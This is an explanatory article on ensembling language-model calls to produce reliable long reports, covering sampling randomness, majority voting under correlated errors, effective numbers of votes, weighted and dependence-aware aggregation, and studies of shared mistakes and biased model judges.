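# Combining many language-model calls to write reliable long reports

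## What does it mean to write one report with many model calls?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and continues it piece by piece. A call is one request to such a model and the text it returns. A person can get a long report from a single call, or write software that makes dozens or hundreds of calls and puts the results together. An ensemble is a set of calls on the same task whose outputs are combined into one result.

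The idea is older than language models. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) recounts that in machine learning and information retrieval, combining several imperfect predictors often gives better accuracy than using any one of them. For reports, the hope is that ten drafts together contain enough information to expose the mistakes in each. The main obstacle is that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten drafts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

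### Why the same request gives different texts

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two calls with the same prompt diverge once they draw different tokens.

Temperature is a number, t, that adjusts how randomly the software picks the next token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they sum to one, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains. Suppose the text so far is "The most common side effect was", and the model gives "nausea" 80% and "headache" 20%. At t = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At t = 2 they become 67% and 33%, and at t = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%. At t = 0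 the software always picks the more likely token.

In practice, a model run at temperature 0 usually doesn't give the same text every time, though in theory it should. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. A 20-page report has more than ten thousand tokens, so there are many places where a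 near-tie can occur.

Raising the temperature makes drafts more varied but can make them less accurate. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematical reasoning to wrong tokens drawn at a few sensitive positions. Mixing several temperatures seems to add little. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that the best possible mix usually only modestly increased the chance of getting at least one right answer in K samples, compared with a single well-tuned temperature. Randomness also doesn't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested four open models on 1,094 questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the rate of complete recall by at most 0.46 percentage points.

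Many current models don't let developers change the temperature. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature, and a user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quoted an OpenAI error message indicating that the model accepted only the default of 1. Developers who want more varied drafts then have to change the prompt or source material, or use a different model.

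### Five ways to use extra calls

Take a hospital committee that wants a 20-page report on the safety of a drug. Its software could spend extra calls in five ways.

The software could vote or select. To vote, it asks the same model a narrow question ten times, such as whether the drug's label warns of liver injury, and keeps the most frequent answer. This method is called self-consistency. To select, it requests ten drafts of the whole report and keeps one, which requires a way to score them. Researchers often compare a selector with an oracle selector, an imaginary one that picks a correct answer whenever the candidates include one. If at least one of ten answers is right on 90 questions out of 100, the oracle selector gets 90 right, and no real selector choosing from the same answers can do better.

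The calls could discuss their drafts, with each call reading the others and revising its own, perhaps for several rounds. *MArgE* (2025) describes debate among models as computationally intensive and limited by how much debate text a model can process. Length is therefore a practical problem, since five drafts of the committee's report already come to 100 pages.

One more call could fuse the drafts by writing a new text from all of them. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a feature that does this. According to Thomson Reuters, its Model Council sends a query to three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini), and a fourth call writes a single answer. Microsoft has a more cautious feature, also called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report. It keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, leaving the reader to merge them.

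It could add a checker, which is a model, program or person that judges a claim or draft after it is written. In Microsoft's Critique feature, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews its structure, completeness and citations. A grounded check compares a claim with evidence from outside the draft, rather than judging only whether the draft seems plausible. For the drug report, this could mean looking up the rate of liver injury in the trial publication or recalculating a percentage from the patient counts.

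Finally, it could divide the work. Decomposition splits a task into smaller parts that separate calls do and check. For example, one call could cover heart risks, another interactions with other drugs, and a third use in pregnancy. Research agents, which search for material and write reports on it, mostly work this way. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: planning the sub-goals, turning them into search queries, exploring the web, and writing the report. A task can have many parts. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a beta feature in which an agent facing, say, hundreds of documents writes a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. Calls that write different chapters do different tasks, so they don't form an ensemble, and a vote among them can't correct an error in one chapter.

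Real systems mix these. A system might divide the report into chapters, draft each chapter three times, fuse the drafts and check the result.

### Two kinds of ensemble, two kinds of error

An ensemble can either sample one model repeatedly or use different models, which makes it a panel. The choice affects which errors the ensemble can expose.

Suppose one draft of the drug report gives the rate of dizziness as 21% where the trial found 2.1%, and the other nine drafts have it right. This is an idiosyncratic error, meaning one that appears in one output and is unlikely to recur in the others. When *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compared several summaries of the same news story, the ones it rejected often missed key terms or had imprecise details peculiar to one run.

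Now suppose the model's training data contain many web pages repeating an outdated claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy, and eight out of ten drafts repeat it. Comparing the drafts makes this shared error look well confirmed. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out that majority voting amplifies the mistake when only a minority of samples contain the right answer. A panel helps if the other models learned something different about the drug, but it may not help if they learned from the same web pages.

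Error correlation is the degree to which two calls or two models are wrong on the same items. One way to express its effect is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Ten drafts might count as only two or three effective votes, and shared errors limit how much additional votes can add.

### What "trustworthy" can mean for a report

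At least five different properties go by this name, and a system can improve one while damaging another.

- Claim precision is the share of a report's claims that are true. To measure it, evaluators split the text into atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in a chosen body of evidence clearly supports it, and divides the supported claims by all claims. This is a stand-in for truth, and only as good as the evidence.
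- Coverage is the share of the facts a good report should contain that this one does contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it against a reference list of facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds weights for importance, since omitting a fatal side effect is worse than omitting the colour of the tablet.
- Citation support is the share of claims that their cited sources actually bear out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, list invented citations among the ways in which a finished manuscript can fail.
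- Sound reasoning across sections means that the parts fit together and the conclusions follow. Every sentence about the drug may be true while the recommendation ignores the kidney risk described ten pages earlier.
- The last property is the chance that the whole report contains no error at all.

The clearest conflict is between precision and coverage. A writer can raise precision by deleting every claim that looks doubtful, but some of the deleted claims will be true and important. The same conflict arises when software combines ten drafts. Keeping only the claims that appear in all ten removes most of the rare findings along with the idiosyncratic errors, while keeping every claim that appears in any draft preserves both.

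F1@K, a common score that balances precision and recall, can rank the same two reports differently depending on the evaluator's choice of K. K is the number of supported claims after which the reader stops caring about more. If S is the number of supported claims in a report, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) defines recall as S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose a short report has 100 claims, all supported, and a long one has 300 claims, of which 297 are supported. The short report scores higher when K = 100 (1.00 to 0.995), but the long one scores higher when K = 300 (0.99 to 0.50).

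How well a report's citations support its claims can also differ from whether those claims are true. A report that faithfully cites a retracted trial scores well on support but is still wrong, and a correct statement with no source scores poorly.

### The arithmetic of length

A 20-page report with 15 claims per page contains 300 claims. Suppose each claim has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the rest. The expected number of errors is 300 × 0.01 = 3, and the chance that the report has no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

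| Chance that each claim is true | Expected errors in 300 claims | Chance of no error in 100 claims | Chance of no error in 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 3 | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 90% | 74% |
| 99.98% | 0.06 | 98% | 94% |

For a 300-claim report to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate has to fall to roughly one claim in 5,850. Adding chapters increases coverage but also makes it more likely that the report contains an error, even if the error rate per claim stays the same.

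The weak assumption here is that errors are independent. In real texts they cluster, because one mistake leads to others. Choi and Li note that a single unlucky token can set off a run of errors, and Zhang and colleagues say similarly that an invented step early in a plan passes errors to everything that follows. In the drug report, a call that misreads the dose in a key trial may then write ten wrong sentences about it.

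Suppose then that the 300 claims come in 30 groups of ten, and that each group is entirely right with probability 99% and entirely wrong otherwise. Each claim still has a 1% chance of being false, so the expected number of errors is still 3, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. But a report is now free of errors if 30 independent groups are right, rather than 300 independent claims, and the probability of that is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The errors are concentrated in fewer reports, and those with any errors have between 11 and 12 on average.

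So the committee can't tell from an average error count how often it will get a clean report. If errors cluster, a checker who finds one false claim should reread everything that relies on the same source.

### Why a report is harder to vote on than a multiple-choice answer

Majority voting requires software to count matching answers. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes the typical cases as a mathematical expression or one option from a fixed list. If a model answers a four-option question ten times, there are at most four different answers to count votes for. If it drafts a 20-page report ten times, each draft gets one vote, because no two contain the same sentences.

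Choi and Li observe that in open-ended writing, a majority is "no longer directly countable". Instead of counting identical answers, their method measures overlap in wording and picks a draft that resembles the others. Overlap in wording is a loose substitute for agreement on facts. "Liver injury occurred in 3% of patients" and "Liver injury occurred in 30% of patients" share nearly every word, but the rates differ tenfold.

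Software can instead split the drafts into atomic claims and count how many drafts contain each one. Matching the claims is hard because one draft may state in a single sentence what another spreads over three. *LongRecall* notes that any combination of claims in a text might together cover a given fact. A draft with 300 claims has about 10^90 combinations, so practical methods must take shortcuts. Omissions are also hard to interpret, a problem that doesn't arise on a multiple-choice test where every voter answers every question. If three drafts out of ten mention a rare heart rhythm disorder, the other seven may omit it because the evidence was lacking or because it never came up during drafting. A simple count treats both cases as votes against the claim.

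There is also rarely a complete list of facts to check a report against. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define such a list for an open-ended long text, and *Beyond Precision* argues that the request itself doesn't settle which facts belong on it. The committee asked for a report on safety but did not say whether that includes overdoses, use in children or interactions with alcohol. To find out whether ten calls served the committee better than one, someone would have to list the required facts by hand, from the drug's label and the trial reports, before reading any of the drafts.

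## Why do shared errors put a ceiling on what voting can achieve?

The easiest thing to vote on is a claim with two possible answers, such as whether the drug's label warns of liver injury. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed when a jury is more reliable than its individual members. His result explains why asking a model nine times might be more reliable than asking it once, but it assumes that voters make errors independently, and language models often repeat the same errors.

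### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is right.
- Every voter has the same probability, p, of being right.
- That probability is above one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.

If all four hold, a majority vote among three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one of them. Its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

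The majority of nine voters is right when at least five of them are. If each voter is right 68% of the time, the probability that exactly m are right is C(9, m) × 0.68^m × 0.32^(9 − m), where C(9, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of nine. This is 19.2% for five, 27.2% for six, 24.8% for seven, 13.2% for eight and 3.1% for nine, so the majority is right about 87% of the time. With 25 such voters the figure is 97%, and with 101 it is above 99.9%.

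By the same theorem, voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 38% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. This matters because a model that averages 68% accuracy is nearly always right on some questions and usually wrong on others.

### What correlation does to the vote

Let X_i be 1 if voter i is right and 0 if not. Each X_i has mean p and variance p(1 − p), where variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. Let S be the share of the N voters who are right, and let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' X_i values. ρ is 0 if the voters' errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together.

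The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share:

Var(S) = [Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p)] / N² = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, the variance of S is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The share of right votes then approaches p on every question, and since p is above one half, the majority is right. With ρ above 0, the variance shrinks only to ρp(1 − p). If p = 0.68 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of S never falls below about 26 percentage points. Even with thousands of voters, most of them will be wrong on some questions.

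The effective number of votes, k_eff, is the number of independent voters whose share of right votes would have the same variance as that of the k correlated voters. Setting the variance for independent voters, p(1 − p)/k_eff, equal to the variance for correlated voters, p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as k grows.

| Correlation ρ | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Limit, 1/ρ |
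|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten drafts are worth 2.7 votes, and the next ninety add only about half a vote.

### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, not how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose someone samples one model many times on two sets of yes/no questions. In set A, each call is right with probability 90% on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. In set B, each call is right with probability 80% on nine out of ten questions and 30% on the rest. Both sets have an average accuracy of 75% and a correlation between calls of 0.12, so the effective number of votes can't exceed about eight in either. Yet with enough calls, the majority is right on every question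 in set A but on only 90% of those in set B.

The ceiling therefore depends on how many questions a typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right. The example also shows why calls to one model are correlated across questions, even though they are independent random draws for any given question. If one call gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next call is more likely to get it wrong too.

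When some votes are more correlated than others, the formula can overstate the benefit of voting. For example, suppose eight of ten votes come from identical copies of one model and two come from identical copies of another, unrelated model. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.64, so the formula gives about 1.5 effective votes. But the eight copies always form the majority, so the panel is exactly as accurate as one of them.

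The formula also counts only whether two voters are both wrong. On a question with many possible answers, such as the percentage of patients with dizziness, two different wrong numbers do less harm than two identical ones.

### The error that remains with unlimited voters

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated an explicit ceiling for one model of correlated errors. They used a Gaussian copula, which links yes/no events through hidden variables that follow a bell curve. For each question, voter j has a hidden score:

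Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

U is the same for all voters and represents how easy the question is, while ξ_j is voter j's own luck. Both are standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Voter j is wrong if its score falls below a threshold, τ. For every voter to have an error rate of e, τ must equal Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

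Once U is fixed, the voters' errors are independent, and each voter is wrong with probability Φ((τ − √ρ × U)/√(1 − ρ)). With unlimited voters, the share of wrong votes equals that probability. It is above one half whenever U is below τ/√ρ, so the majority is wrong with this probability:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

If e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, then Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ is −0.84/0.63, or −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.09. One voter is wrong 20% of the time, and a vote among an unlimited number of voters is still wrong about 9% of the time. With the same e, the remaining error would be 0.4% if ρ were 0.1 and 17% if ρ were 0.8.

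The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors. With e = 0.2, a hidden correlation of 0.4 produces an error correlation of about 0.23. Putting 0.4 into the formula for effective votes would give a limit of 2.5, but the correct limit is about 4.4.

A simple majority is the best possible voting rule when the voters are interchangeable, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and errors don't depend on which answer is right. Under these assumptions, no other voting rule can get below this floor.

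Real panels only roughly meet these conditions. Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to 12 models on 8,366 true/false statements made from medical exam questions and found an average hidden correlation of 0.55. The fitted copula closely reproduced how often several models were wrong on the same statement. This supports the general approach, but the fit used a separate correlation for each pair of models, while the floor formula assumes the same correlation for every pair.

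The accuracy curves from Turkmen and colleagues are weaker evidence for a floor on error. On general-knowledge questions, error rose from 14.1% with the best six-model panel to about 17.1% with all 13 models. They attribute much of this rise to their voting rule, which looks up each combination of votes in a table built from training data. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations, but the table was built from only 8,000 training statements.

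### Why the best panel need not contain the most accurate models

If errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. Turkmen and colleagues prove this by showing that a better model's answers can be made to match a worse model's by adding random noise. A panel that includes the better model can therefore do anything that a panel with the worse one can.

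Voting cannot improve accuracy when models always make the same mistakes. If three such models are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Three models that are each right only 75% of the time do better if their errors are independent, because their majority vote is right 84% of the time.

Turkmen and colleagues built panels one model at a time, each time adding the model that supplied the most new information about the right answer. On the medical statements, this method first picked two OpenAI models with accuracies of 83% and 82%. It then chose Qwen3-235b (77%), Kimi K2 (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (73%) over other strong OpenAI models. This panel was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models.

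That gain is small. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so four extra models removed less than one error per hundred statements. Giving too much weight to diversity can also backfire. A selection rule that simply penalised overlap between models added two models with accuracies of about 66%, and its error levelled off at around 17.3%.

### An older test with independently written software

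Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs the versions side by side and uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and describes expense as a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with the idea again.

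The method comes from hardware, where spare components make a machine more reliable because physical parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to design faults in software.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, Knight and Leveson ran a million automated tests on each version, and many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. They rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level.

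Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the programs were individually extremely reliable but failed together far more often than expected. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem the programmers had solved. Some supporters of N-version programming still objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

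Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Even if the programmers never communicate, some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

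Independent failure would give only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose several programs are written separately, and each fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program has a 10% chance of failing. The average failure rate is still one in a thousand, but two programs now fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often.

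The same reasoning applies to a panel of language models from different companies. Separate development removes some causes of shared error, but the hard questions are still the same for every model. Shared training data is a further cause, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't assume.

Testing can't easily show whether a very reliable system avoids shared errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. They also find the informal arguments for this assumption too weak to accept it as an axiom.

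### Can better weighting undo the dependence?

A plain majority vote gives a strong model and a weak one equal weight. If errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's accuracy. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% voter outvotes five 60% voters.

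Using this rule requires knowing each voter's accuracy, which is difficult without an answer key. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating it in 1979. Applied to several models judging the same 300 claims, it works like this:

1. Start with a guess at each model's accuracy.
2. Use those accuracies to calculate, for each claim, how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Re-estimate each model's accuracy from how often it gave the answers that now look likely.
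4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, the models' votes are independent. Two models that share a misconception violate this assumption. Their agreement makes both look reliable, so the method may give extra weight to the misconception it should discount.

#### Modelling which judges vote together

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, represented the dependence between judges with an Ising model. This kind of model comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here the atoms are language-model judges voting 0 or 1 on an item. Each judge has a number for its tendency to vote 1, and each pair has a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to.

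If the couplings are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with fitted weights that account for the couplings. If the couplings depend on which answer is right, the best rule must also weight pairs of votes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges whose votes are 0, 1 and 1. A method that uses each judge's true error rates but treats their errors as independent gives a 97% probability that the answer is 1. The correct probability, accounting for the dependence, is 4%. The numbers are contrived, since two of the three judges vote 1 more often when the right answer is 0. The example proves that ignoring dependence can reverse a confident conclusion, but not how often this happens.

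The main theorems describe what happens as the number of judges grows. In the first, each judge alone is no more accurate than a coin toss. When the right answer is 1, most judges give the same answer, whether 1 or 0, but when it is 0, their votes split about evenly. A method that assumes the judges are independent gets no information from these votes, while one that measures how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors once there are enough judges.

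In the second theorem, every judge is right more than half the time, yet independence-based weighting still fails. Suppose the right answer is 1 for half the items, and on a fifth of those the judges shift together toward 0. Independence-based weighting then stays wrong on 10% of all items, while the best rule's error falls to zero.

This result is consistent with the copula floor, where no rule can remove the remaining error even with unlimited voters, because the two models make different assumptions. In the copula model, the pattern of agreement is the same whichever answer is right, so it can't reveal when the majority is wrong. In the second theorem, the pattern depends on which answer is right, and a nearly unanimous vote for 0 is a sign that the answer is 1. Better aggregation can help only to the extent that real judges' patterns of agreement also depend on the right answer, or that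 the judges differ in ways that better weights can exploit.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was factually correct. None of the methods used the right answers during fitting. The figures are percentages of items judged correctly.

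| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, couplings vary with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

These are gains of about 7 to 10 percentage points over independence-based weighting. They are weaker evidence for using panels, because the comparison doesn't include the best single judge. Most of the gain came from the simpler Ising model. On summaries, the fitted couplings were almost four times as strong for correct summaries as for incorrect ones, but letting the couplings vary with the answer brought no improvement.

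The method also needs a lot of data. For ten judges, fitting the fuller model means estimating 111 numbers, made up of 45 couplings and ten voting tendencies for each answer, plus the overall share of items whose answer is 1. The results in the table used between 1,000 and 3,000 items for fitting, but the hospital committee's report has only 300 claims, so the committee would probably have to pool judgments from many similar reports. The theorems also describe the ideal rule, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet proved that their fitting procedure finds it.

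#### Estimating reliability from agreement

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) returns to the independence assumption and applies a simplified Dawid-Skene method to language models. The method gives each model a single reliability score and assumes that a model, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the incorrect candidate answers.

They prove that, under these assumptions, the pattern of answers determines the reliability scores if there are at least three possible answers and at least three models that aren't exactly at chance. The number of possible answers matters because, with only two, a panel whose members are all right 70% of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as one whose members are all right 30% of the time.

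Rozza and colleagues tested nine small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight sampled answers per model | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights from an answer key, eight sampled answers per model | 76.2% |
| Weights estimated without an answer key, eight sampled answers per model | 76.9% |
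| Oracle selector | 94.3% |

Equal-weight voting did worse than the best model alone because several of the nine models were weak. Estimated weights fixed that and worked about as well as weights from an answer key. But weighted voting beat the best single model by only two points, and most of that gain came from arithmetic problems, where a different model was strongest. On the two largest sets of questions, weighted voting and the best model scored almost the same.

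Rozza and colleagues also checked for shared errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance. To account for this, the researchers added a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that could attract several models. Accuracy fell by about half a point.

One research group gained 7 to 10 points by modelling dependence and another gained nothing, but their tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated a separate coupling for every pair of judges on yes/no questions, while Rozza and colleagues assumed that a whole group of models responds to one lure. The models in Rozza and colleagues' panel also ranged from 24% to 75% in accuracy, so weighting may have been able to do little more than separate strong models from weak ones.

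Estimated weights can fail badly without an obvious warning. In an alternative setting that treated eight samples from a model as a single piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels fell to an average accuracy of 16%. The fitting procedure had estimated that all three models were usually wrong, so it voted against them. Comparing the results with a plain vote revealed most of these failures because the failed fits rarely agreed with it. Even in the recommended setting, the method's average confidence was 99%, but its accuracy was 77%.

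If all ten drafts of the drug report repeat the outdated claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy, every weighting rule that chooses among their answers will return that claim. If two drafts disagree, a system can consider their reasons as well as their votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered many outvoted right answers from small models by comparing the reasoning behind the answers at the point where it diverged (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*).

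## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers. Researchers therefore measure both whether models fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same option on questions they both got wrong.

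On Helm, when both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

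They then used a regression to estimate how much agreement on wrong answers rises with each feature of a pair, holding the other features fixed. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture (network design) | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

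On Helm, then, two very accurate models from unrelated companies would typically agree on more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company. Some pairs from different companies were also unexpectedly similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. When both were wrong, a panel that included them would almost always count the same wrong answer twice.

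A third dataset used ratings instead of fixed options. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as its score minus the human score. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because any quirk in the human score affects both models' errors.

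Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would leave out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, employers hired the best-suited applicants most often when they used the latest models. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

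### Correcting for accuracy

Simply counting how often two models agree makes accurate models look alike. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If each is right half the time, the figure is 50%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that removes this effect, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

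CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would.

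CAPA also corrects two faults in an older measure called error consistency. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. It also uses only each model's top choice. If one model splits its probability 51/49 between two options and another splits it 49/51, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA uses the probabilities themselves. It still assumes that errors spread evenly, so two models will have a higher CAPA if both favor the same plausible wrong option.

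### Judges that share the errors they grade

Developers often use one model to grade another, and shared errors make the grades too high. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge is right on 80, the model it grades is right on 70, and both are right on 65. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts nine wrong answers. It also rejects five right answers to questions it got wrong itself. The graded model therefore scores 65 + 9 = 74 instead of 70.

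In Kim and colleagues' data, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. They marked down models more accurate than themselves, because these judges couldn't credit a right answer they didn't have themselves.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A panel that includes the model that wrote the drug report, or a close relative, may therefore approve the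 report's mistakes too readily.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation needed to calculate the effective number of votes. The 60% agreement on Helm can't be used for this because it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

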